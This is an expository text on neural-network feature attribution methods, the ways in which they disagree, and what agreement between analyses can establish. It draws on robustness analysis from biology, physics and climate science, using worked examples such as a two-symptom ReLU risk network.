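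Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is defined by a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, which makes it harder to interpret than the other methods in this section. An LRP score doesn't estimate a quantity defined independently of the rule that produced it. It shows how that rule divides the output, which need not match the effect of changing anything. When both switches in the staircase network are on, the lamp is off and the output is 0. A stabilised rule then has no relevance to pass down and gives both switches a score of zero, although flipping either one would turn on the lamp.

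Gradients have a different weakness, which researchers call saturation. They can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. A standard example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path. The path is usually a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

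IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

For g, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both symptoms together. At the point (α, α) the neuron's total is 3α − 2, which is below zero for the first two-thirds of the path, so the slopes there are zero. On the last third the slopes are 2 and 1, so the symptoms' scores are 0.67 and 0.33. These add up to 1, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline and any smooth path between the same endpoints, except in some cases where the function has kinks.

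The individual scores, however, depend on the baseline. If the same patient is compared with one who has a fever but a normal pulse, integrated gradients gives 0 to fever and 1 to pulse. If she is compared with a patient who has only the fast pulse, the scores are 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 0.5 each to 0 and 1, and they point out that the two answers belong to different comparisons. It may be fairly clear which comparison the user wants in medicine, but it often isn't for images. A common baseline for images is all black, which means a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network uses that pixel to recognize a black cat.

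Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. In a neural network, the players are the inputs. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, measuring how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

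With g there are two orders. If fever comes first, the output stays at 0, and pulse then raises it to 1. If pulse comes first, fever raises it to 1. Each input gets the whole credit in one order and none in the other, so both score 0.5. With d inputs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

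This also explains why integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree about g. Both go from the baseline to the patient, but by different routes. Integrated gradients raises fever and pulse together, and on the stretch where g changes, its slope is twice as steep for fever as for pulse. The Shapley calculation raises one symptom fully, then the other, and g changes only during the second step, whichever symptom that is.

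Shapley proved that only his division meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, players with interchangeable roles get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for two games combined are the sums of the scores for each. This proof is a large part of the method's appeal. But it applies only once someone has chosen v, which requires defining an absent input, and a network doesn't come with such a definition.

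Suppose a network outputs x₁ (fever) and ignores x₂ (fast pulse), in the hospital where the two always occur together and half of the patients have both. One option is to replace an absent input with values drawn at random from other patients. Learning that our patient has a fast pulse then doesn't change the average output, and the scores are 0.5 for fever and 0 for pulse. The other option is to average the network's outputs for real patients who share the present inputs. All patients with a fast pulse have a fever, so learning about the pulse raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. Both inputs then score 0.25, even though the network ignores pulse.

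Researchers disagree about which option is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the second option confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the first evaluates the network on cases that never occur. The objection about causation seems decisive for claims about what the network uses, because no account of this network should give credit to pulse. The objection about unrealistic cases still matters in practice, because a network can behave more or less arbitrarily on impossible patients.

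Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia data have 2⁴⁶ subsets, about 70 trillion. SHAP and similar tools therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Counterfactual control

Removing an input means setting it to some other value and recording the drop in output:

effect of removing xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ)

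On g, removing the fever takes the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing the fast pulse. The two effects add up to 2, twice the output, because g needs both symptoms. Each number is the correct effect of removing one symptom, but the numbers are not shares of the output. The choice of replacement also matters, as it does for a baseline. Blacking out part of an image, blurring it and filling it in with plausible scenery are three different interventions.

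Removing one input at a time can miss redundant causes, just as it did with the back-up neurons. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* uses a well-known example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so it still shatters if one throw is removed.

The function max(x₁, x₂), which outputs the larger of its inputs, behaves in the same way. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Set either input to 0 and it is still 1. Gradients don't help, because the function has a kink at (1, 1) and its slope there is undefined. Shapley values do register both inputs, since each raises the output when it comes first. But they give the same scores as for g, where the situation is the opposite:

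| Test | g (both inputs needed) | max (either input enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from (1, 1) | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 1 |
| Add one input to (0, 0) | Output stays at 0 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A researcher who only removes inputs will miss the causes in max, and one who only adds them will miss the causes in g. Doing both finds the causes in each function and also distinguishes the two cases, which the Shapley values do not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends the same strategy inside a network, by switching off active components and activating inactive ones. Testing combinations also works if there are few enough of them.

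It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Back-up components like those in GPT-2 small are well documented. But when the paper appeared in 2024, nobody had shown a group of components in a large language model that were fully redundant while all were active. More often, each component adds a little to the effect, and removing one changes the effect measurably.

Instead of choosing a change and observing the output, a researcher can choose an output and search for the smallest change that produces it. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions. For a case ξ and a desired output y*, the search minimises

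λ × (f(x) − y*)² + distance(x, ξ)

over all inputs x, with λ raised until the output is close enough to y*.

For g and a desired output of 0, the search has to reach the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. The nearest point to (1, 1) in straight-line distance is (0.6, 0.8), so the smallest change is −0.4 for fever and −0.2 for pulse. If distance is the sum of the changes to each input, the best solution is to lower fever by 0.5 and leave pulse alone. A user who took these changes as a measure of importance would conclude that pulse matters when using the first distance but not when using the second.

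On f, the same search gives changes of −1.2 and −0.6, which would leave the patient with a fever of −0.2. If the inputs have to stay on their scale, the score reaches zero only when both symptoms are removed completely. So the method supports the narrow but useful claim that this altered case would receive that output and no closer allowed case would. It doesn't measure how much each input contributed to the original output.

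An experimenter can also intervene inside the network. The usual method, activation patching, replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes it for a language model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". The researcher first runs the model on "The managers" and records the activation of one component. She then runs it on "The manager" and measures how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". Finally she runs "The manager" again, with the recorded activation in place of the component's own. The effect is

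m(x with a set to its value on x̃) − m(x)

where x is the original input, x̃ the alternative, a the activation and m the preference for "are". A large effect shows that the component influences the choice of verb on these inputs. It does not show that no other component does.

Patching can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. With both switches on, the staircase network has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. If we replace h₂ with 0, its value when only one switch is on, the output becomes 2. No setting of the switches gives that output, because h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 never normally occur together. The experiment proves that h₂ affects the output, but the size of the effect reflects the artificial combination as much as the network's normal operation.

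Effects like these are not always transitive. Suppose b copies a, and the output is a − b. Changing a changes b, and changing b alone changes the output, but changing a leaves the output at zero because b changes with it. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can therefore miss those that affect an important intermediate step. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a component that helps to continue numbered lists, but no components that fed into it. The paper measured effects on that component instead of on the output, and found earlier components that respond to particular numbers and to increasing sequences.

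### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort analyses of networks using Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). Observing a network gives evidence about association, while changing something and measuring the result gives evidence about intervention. They place activation patching at the intervention level. They place gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME at the association level because none of these four methods intervenes on the process that generated the data.

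That placement is confusing, since the same paper counts changing a model's prompt and observing its output as an intervention. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all run the network on changed inputs. The way to reconcile the two is to specify which system the claim is about. For claims about the world, all these methods belong on the lowest level. For claims about the network alone, the paper's own criterion gives a more varied picture:

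| Level of claim about the network | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Association | M-plots; Shapley values that average over real cases; surrogates fitted to recorded cases; LRP, unless its rule reproduces the gradient |
| Intervention | Permutation importance; partial dependence; activation patching averaged over many inputs |
| Counterfactual | For one case: removal, the smallest-change search, gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values with a fixed baseline, LIME, and patching in a single run |

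Joshi and colleagues would probably object to the last row. They argue that a claim about what would have happened in a particular run needs a model of how everything else would have responded, and that patching alone doesn't supply one. This seems too strict for a fixed network with no random elements. A researcher can run the same patient through g again with one number changed, and the network itself determines how everything else responds. Ann can't live through the same headache again without her aspirin, so nobody can find out whether she would have recovered without it.

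Their objection is much stronger when a claim is about a concept instead of a number. For example, to determine whether a language model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers have to know which internal values amount to recognising harm and which others should stay the same. They can't learn either by setting a few activations and seeing the model refuse.

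The levels are easy to confuse even in claims about the network alone. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can identify parts of speech from the activations of the early language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that BERT uses it. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information from the activations, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

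Most of the possible overstatements in their pilot study were one level above the evidence, typically claims about "the circuit" for a task based on a patching experiment. In 12.4% of all claims the gap was two levels, as when a paper says that a model "encodes" something because a probe succeeded. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

These figures are rough because a language model did the initial grading, with some human checks, and the seven models that graded every claim agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The share of possible overstatements falls from 53.5% to 47% if "the circuit" and similar phrases are read only as names for what the researchers found. The wording still matters to anyone who relies on these papers without knowing the field's conventions.

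An intervention on a network is not an intervention on the world, however careful we are about the levels. Setting fever to zero in g lowers the risk score from 1 to 0, which is excellent causal evidence about g. Suppose a doctor therefore gives the patient a drug that lowers her temperature. Her score would fall, but if the fever was dangerous only as a sign of an infection, the infection would remain and she could be just as ill as before. The drug would probably also slow her pulse, which the experiment on g held fixed.

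## How often methods agree, and why

A researcher can easily see whether two analyses of the two-symptom network agree. With twenty inputs and a thousand patients, the researcher has to define agreement before measuring it, and the definition affects the result.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable. Most looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement.

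Suppose two methods explain why a network refused someone a loan, with positive scores for inputs that favoured refusal (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Income | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Postcode | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Savings | −0.01 | −0.03 |

If we rank the inputs by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and take the top two where a measure needs a shortlist, the results are:

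| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the shortlist that both methods have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, in the same position and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order | 0.7 |
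| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs | 0.6 |

The methods contradict each other about income, but four of the six measures don't detect this. The rank correlation is below 1 because the methods put the three smallest scores in opposite orders. That difference is much less important, since none of those scores differs by more than 0.02 between the methods. None of the measures accounts for the size of the scores.

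Methods can also agree simply because their lists include most of the available inputs. Any two lists of five inputs out of seven share at least three, so their feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

### Disagreement in practice

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of a case. They used models trained on four datasets: COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, 1,000 German loan applications, news sentences, and photographs. They counted a rank correlation below 0.5, or a score below 0.75 on any other measure, as a non-trivial disagreement.

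On the COMPAS data, which have seven inputs, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed less. The pattern also held for logistic regression, so it doesn't require a complicated model.

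The methods disagreed more on text. For the top 11 words in a sentence, roughly a quarter of its length, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, though random orders would score about 0.02. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when they scored whole regions of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters. That may well be true, but this comparison can't show it because the methods also differ.

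Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had seen them disagree. To study how people handle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for a COMPAS prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. If someone picks an explanation because it fits their expectations, it can't count as support for those expectations.

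Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

### Agreement as a test of quality

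Some researchers have used agreement to judge whether a method works. Many language models have an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining information. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against reading these weights as importance scores, partly because the weights correlated poorly with other importance scores. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention a better explanation.

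In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether the other methods agreed with each other. They trained a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on five text datasets. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT is a backward method like LRP that measures everything relative to a baseline.

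Their measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Excluding comparisons between a method and the SHAP version built on it, the average was 0.27, so two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT.

Although both versions of SHAP are meant to estimate Shapley values, their correlation on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the dataset. Grad-SHAP agreed more with integrated gradients, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.55, because it builds on that method's calculation.

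Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is not a test of quality. If the established methods don't agree with one another, a new method can't be expected to agree with them all. Using agreement as a test also assumes that there is one ideal ranking, but several may be equally faithful to the network. In a longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they add that similar explanations can have a low correlation. For one film review, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet their average τ was 0.01.

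These arguments are convincing, but the 2022 paper proposes an unconvincing remedy, which is to have people check whether explanations match human intuition. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, but a network can rely on something no person would have thought of. The 2021 paper's advice to use diagnostic tests of the methods themselves is better.

### Different quantities or unstable results

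Most of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, demonstrate this with a network trained on data that they generated from a known formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ has an average of 0 and X₂ an average of 2. Suppose the network has learned the formula perfectly, and consider a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. The gradient gives both inputs a score of 1, because the output rises equally fast with either. Gradient times input gives them 1 and 2. Integrated gradients, with the average case as its baseline, gives 1 and 0, because X₂ is at its average. So X₂ is as important as X₁, more important or irrelevant, depending on the method, and all three results are correct because the methods measure different things.

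This also explains why two methods can agree on one measure and conflict on another. Across many cases, the scores X₂ and X₂ − 2 rise and fall together, so they correlate perfectly. Within a single case, subtracting 2 can move X₂ from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. Most methods other than plain gradients correlated well for each input variable across cases, even though their rankings within cases often differed.

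The other explanation is instability. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. Instability is unlikely to explain much of what Krishna and colleagues found, because they used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier work recommended.

Gradients can be unstable without any randomness. In the network g = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), a patient with fever x₁ = 0.6 and pulse x₂ = 0.81 has gradient-times-input scores of 1.2 and 0.81. If her pulse were 0.79, both scores would be 0, although the output would fall only from 0.01 to 0.

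To separate these explanations, Sarpong and Commey propose checking three things before reporting that two methods conflict:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions, which determine what takes the place of an absent input.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.

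The methods disagree in substance only if they match on all of this and still give different results. Comparing a plain gradient with KernelSHAP, for example, fails the second check because a plain gradient has no baseline.

The protocol is useful but omits the path from the baseline to the patient. On g, integrated gradients and Shapley values explain the same output from the same baseline, with no sampling error, but give different scores because they take different paths. Sarpong and Commey elsewhere include the path among the choices that two methods must share, and the protocol should include it too.

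Their principle that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model" goes too far. With the same settings, the same two methods agree exactly on f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and disagree on g, so the networks must matter too. If a network adds up a separate effect for each input, integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline always agree. A difference between them therefore shows that the inputs interact.

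### Searching for regions of agreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, turn this into a method. They attribute disagreement to two sources, interactions between inputs and statistical dependence between inputs, and look for parts of the data where these are weak. One of their examples is the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₂ is 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half. In a single case, replacing x₁ with its average of 0 changes the output by 3x₁x₂, which can be large. But the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, because the positive and negative effects cancel out. If we split the data by x₂, the disagreement disappears: the effect of x₁ is 3x₁ in one half and −3x₁ in the other, whichever way we measure it.

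Grouping cases can also remove disagreements caused by dependence between features. In the same example, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1 than when it is −1. An M-plot for x₄ therefore includes some of the effect of x₃, while partial dependence does not. Within a group of cases that share the same x₃, the two curves match.

GRANITE finds such groups much as a decision-tree algorithm does. It tries splitting the data at various values of each input, keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement between two chosen explanations, and repeats this within each part. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle hire from the time and the weather. For a neural network, they compared partial dependence with the curves for individual cases. Disagreement fell to 26% of its original level after one split, 10% after two levels of splits, and 3% after three. In another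 model, a split between working days and other days separated a rush-hour pattern from an afternoon one.

Agreement within these regions doesn't confirm the explanations, since the program chose the regions to produce it. But the regions do show where a simple description of each input's effect on the network's output is adequate. Herbinger and colleagues note that the approach works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, agreement may require so many regions that the result is no longer easy to interpret.

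### Agreement that follows from algebra

Some methods agree because their formulas give the same result. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show this for linear models in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For such a model, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (removing one input at a time) return each weight times its input, if absent inputs are set to zero. In the linear model of school grades, the first group of methods gives the Portuguese grade 0.77 for every student, and the second gives it 0.77 × 12 = 9.24 for a student with a 12 in Portuguese.

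Several methods also give the same scores for ReLU networks without biases, because the gradient in these networks is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the input, so it equals gradient times input. The basic LRP rule and the standard version of DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also give these scores.

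Biases break some of these equalities, as they did on g, where integrated gradients no longer matched gradient times input. Even then, methods can give similar results. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, because DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function with an average gradient. The approximation fails in some recurrent networks that multiply internal values together.

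Han and colleagues also give a more general account of why methods resemble one another. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around a case. The methods differ in which altered cases they use and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its slopes:

| Method | Altered cases | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The case plus extremely small random noise | Slopes |
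| SmoothGrad | The case plus larger random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The case plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | All inputs multiplied by the same number, just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs multiplied by the same number, anywhere from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion | Some inputs set to zero, with a different weighting of the combinations for each method | Outputs |

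No linear model can fit a nonlinear network everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that, for any explanation that fits well around a case, there is another set of altered cases on which its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best possible linear model. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a specified set of altered cases.

In their experiments, methods did best on the test that resembled their own definitions. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the inputs that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. The methods that use scaling or zeroing did best when they set those inputs to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

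When two methods must give equal scores, their agreement adds no evidence, since they would agree even on an untrained network with random weights. Agreement is more informative when the methods could have disagreed. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has no bias, at the point (2, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients must agree, and both give 2 and −1. Shapley values give 1.5 and −0.5, and removing one input at a time gives 1 and −1. Agreement among all four would have been evidence about the network's behaviour between zero and this point.

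### Correlation as reassurance in a cancer study

In *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020) trained a ReLU network to distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue using 54,675 measurements of gene activity per sample. It classified 95.7% of the test samples correctly. They used LRP to identify the important genes and neurons, and reported that the choice of gradient method made little difference because the methods' results were correlated.

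With their version of LRP, the scores must equal gradient times input, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the two would have correlated whatever the network had learned. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could have given different results, because the network has biases and both methods require a baseline. A correlation with either would show that these factors mattered little here, but not that the scores were faithful or that the genes cause cancer.

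Hanczar and colleagues write that the goal is to explain "how the model works and not how biology works", and that a model learns correlations, not causes. They also made a more informative check by comparing gene rankings with a public database of links between genes and diseases. Cancer-related genes were over-represented among the genes that LRP ranked highest, with p-values around 0.05 for most list lengths. A ranking based on the network's weights did worse. This is modest evidence that the network relies on genes with a known link to cancer, but a gene can be linked to cancer because tumours change its activity, even if it doesn't help cause the disease.

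## When agreement is evidence

Scientists in many fields trust a result more if they can reach it in several ways. Philosophers call this robustness analysis, and they have disagreed since the 1960s about what it can establish. Their arguments apply to neural networks too, because agreement between two analyses is evidence for a claim only if the analyses would probably have disagreed had the claim been false.

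### Independent lies

The dictum about truth and independent lies comes from Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model of an animal population might need 100 simultaneous equations that nobody could solve, so biologists simplify. They then have trouble telling whether a result comes from the biology in the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed deriving the result from several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways.

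One of his results, that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions, passed this test. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from another with a continuous range of them. In both models he left out genetics and considered only what would be best for the population, so he added a third model that included a gene, and the result held there too.

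Another result failed, although two models supported it. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase, and K is the size that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from this equation that a higher r leads to a smaller average population, and one of them had found the same in a model of predators and prey that had no K. But Levins traced both results to a single feature: a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may not be true of real animals. Subtracting a term px for deaths from other predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 if r is 0.2, and 800 if r is 0.5.

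The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised Levins's idea in 1981. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts his calculation that if n independent methods are each wrong with probability p, they are all wrong with probability pⁿ. Wimsatt also described a case where models only appeared to be independent. Several mathematical models had all implied that group selection, in which traits spread because they benefit a whole group, was too weak to matter. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade showed that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection, and found that it had strong effects in his experiments on flour beetles.

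In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to the whole approach. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But if every model is false, their agreement doesn't prove that their shared conclusion is true. Orzack and Sober added that models with a common assumption can't be independent.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false. The models share a common core, C, and differ in their simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result both with V₁ and with V₂, the result doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If the list of simplifications covers every reasonable alternative, C implies the result by itself. Whether C is true is a separate question, which Levins left to observation.

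I find this reply convincing. When a researcher analyses one fitted network in three ways, the core is the network and its training data. The analyses differ in their choice of baseline, path or size of change. Agreement can show that a finding doesn't depend on those choices, but not that the core is right about patients.

In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that accounts of robustness get their apparent support from logical truths, which an ideal reasoner would already know. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real scientists are not ideal reasoners. They learn something when an assumption that seemed necessary for a result turns out to be dispensable. But Lehtinen accepts that this doesn't make the existing data stronger direct evidence for the result. Data can support the result only indirectly, for example if it depends on the same core as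 another prediction that has already passed a test.

Lehtinen points out that agreement among experiments is different because each experiment adds an observation. Analyzing a network adds an observation of the network, but not of the patients.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Some of the best examples of robustness in science come from varying the conditions of one experiment rather than from using independent methods. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He wondered whether their unusual shape was responsible, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. To test whether the motion came from some vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could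 conclude that the motion came from movements within the fluid.

Schupbach points out that these experiments had a great deal in common. Two experiments with different pollens in the same water could both go wrong because of the water, so their errors weren't independent, and learning that one was misleading would make the other more suspect. But the second experiment was still useful because it ruled out the shape of one plant's pollen as the explanation.

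Schupbach makes this the general requirement. A new method counts if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts that it will agree with the earlier ones, while some rival explanation of the earlier results strongly predicts that it won't. If it does agree, the rival is practically eliminated. The gain is larger when the rival was more probable. Suppose the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and the new result is certain unless the rival is true. Eliminating a rival with a probability of 0.4 raises the favoured hypothesis's probability to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Eliminating one with a probability of 0.05 raises it only to 0.42.

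For a neural network, this means choosing a second analysis that tests another possible explanation for the first result. If SHAP gives fever a high score, the choice of baseline might be responsible, so the researcher can rerun SHAP with a different one. The method might also give similar scores for any network, which she can check by running it on a network with random weights. A second method that would go wrong in the same way adds little evidence, even if its formula looks very different.

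### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network relies on fever, and she has several methods for testing this. Each method gives a positive result 80% of the time if the network does rely on fever (its detection rate) and 30% of the time if it doesn't (its false-positive rate). These numbers are invented, and real ones have to come from tests in which the right answer is known.

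If the methods err independently and three of them give positive results, the probability that the claim is true is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 = 0.95

These results are about 19 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.512/0.027.

Now suppose the methods share a flaw that makes all of them give positive results in 20% of the cases where the claim is false. In the other 80% they err independently, at a rate of 12.5%. Each method's false-positive rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so a test of the methods one at a time would reveal no difference. But the probability that all three are wrong together is now

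0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2016

and the probability that the claim is true is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.2016), or 0.72. A single positive result would have given 0.73, so the two extra analyses have made the claim very slightly less likely.

| Number of methods, all positive | Probability of the claim if errors are independent | Probability of the claim with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
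| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | 0.46 |

The last column falls because even good methods sometimes miss a true claim. Eight methods that each detect a true claim 80% of the time will all detect it only 17% of the time, whereas the flaw, when present, always makes all eight results positive. Eight positive results out of eight therefore point to the flaw.

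This decline depends on the methods missing true claims independently. If they tend to succeed and fail together, the likelihood ratio can reach 0.8/0.2, or 4. Even methods that never missed a true claim couldn't raise it above 1/0.2, or 5, because the flaw alone produces unanimous positive results in 20% of the cases where the claim is false. A ratio of 5 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.83, and adding more methods with the same flaw can't raise it further.

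A positive result from a method that avoids the flaw can be much stronger evidence. Adding a fourth positive result to the three that gave 0.72 lowers the probability to 0.67 if the fourth method shares the flaw. If the fourth method has the same detection rate but the flaw misleads it only 5% of the time, the probability rises to at least 0.97. This illustrates Schupbach's point that one analysis that would probably have exposed the flaw is stronger evidence than any number of analyses that wouldn't have.

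### Climate models and triangulation

Climate scientists often cite agreement among models. Pirtle and colleagues, whose survey Schupbach cites, found 118 articles since 1990 in six leading climate journals that used it to inspire confidence in their results. The philosopher Wendy Parker examined this reasoning in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), and her conclusions were mostly negative. Agreement would make a prediction likely to be true if, for instance, scientists had good reason to think that at least one model in the set was right about it. For most interesting predictions about the future climate, she found that they couldn't yet show this. Nor had anyone designed the sets of models to cover the range of reasonable alternatives, and the models had some simplifications and errors in common. (The case that greenhouse gases warm the planet doesn't rest on agreement among models alone.)

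*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) identifies a further difficulty in applying Schupbach's account to models. Brownian motion happens in the world, so movements in the fluid can explain why every experiment detected it. But suppose several epidemiological models predict that a measure will end an outbreak. The fact that the measure would work explains the agreement only if the models track the real disease. Similarly, a fact about what causes pneumonia deaths can explain agreement among analyses of a network only if the network has captured that fact, and whether it has is what is in question.

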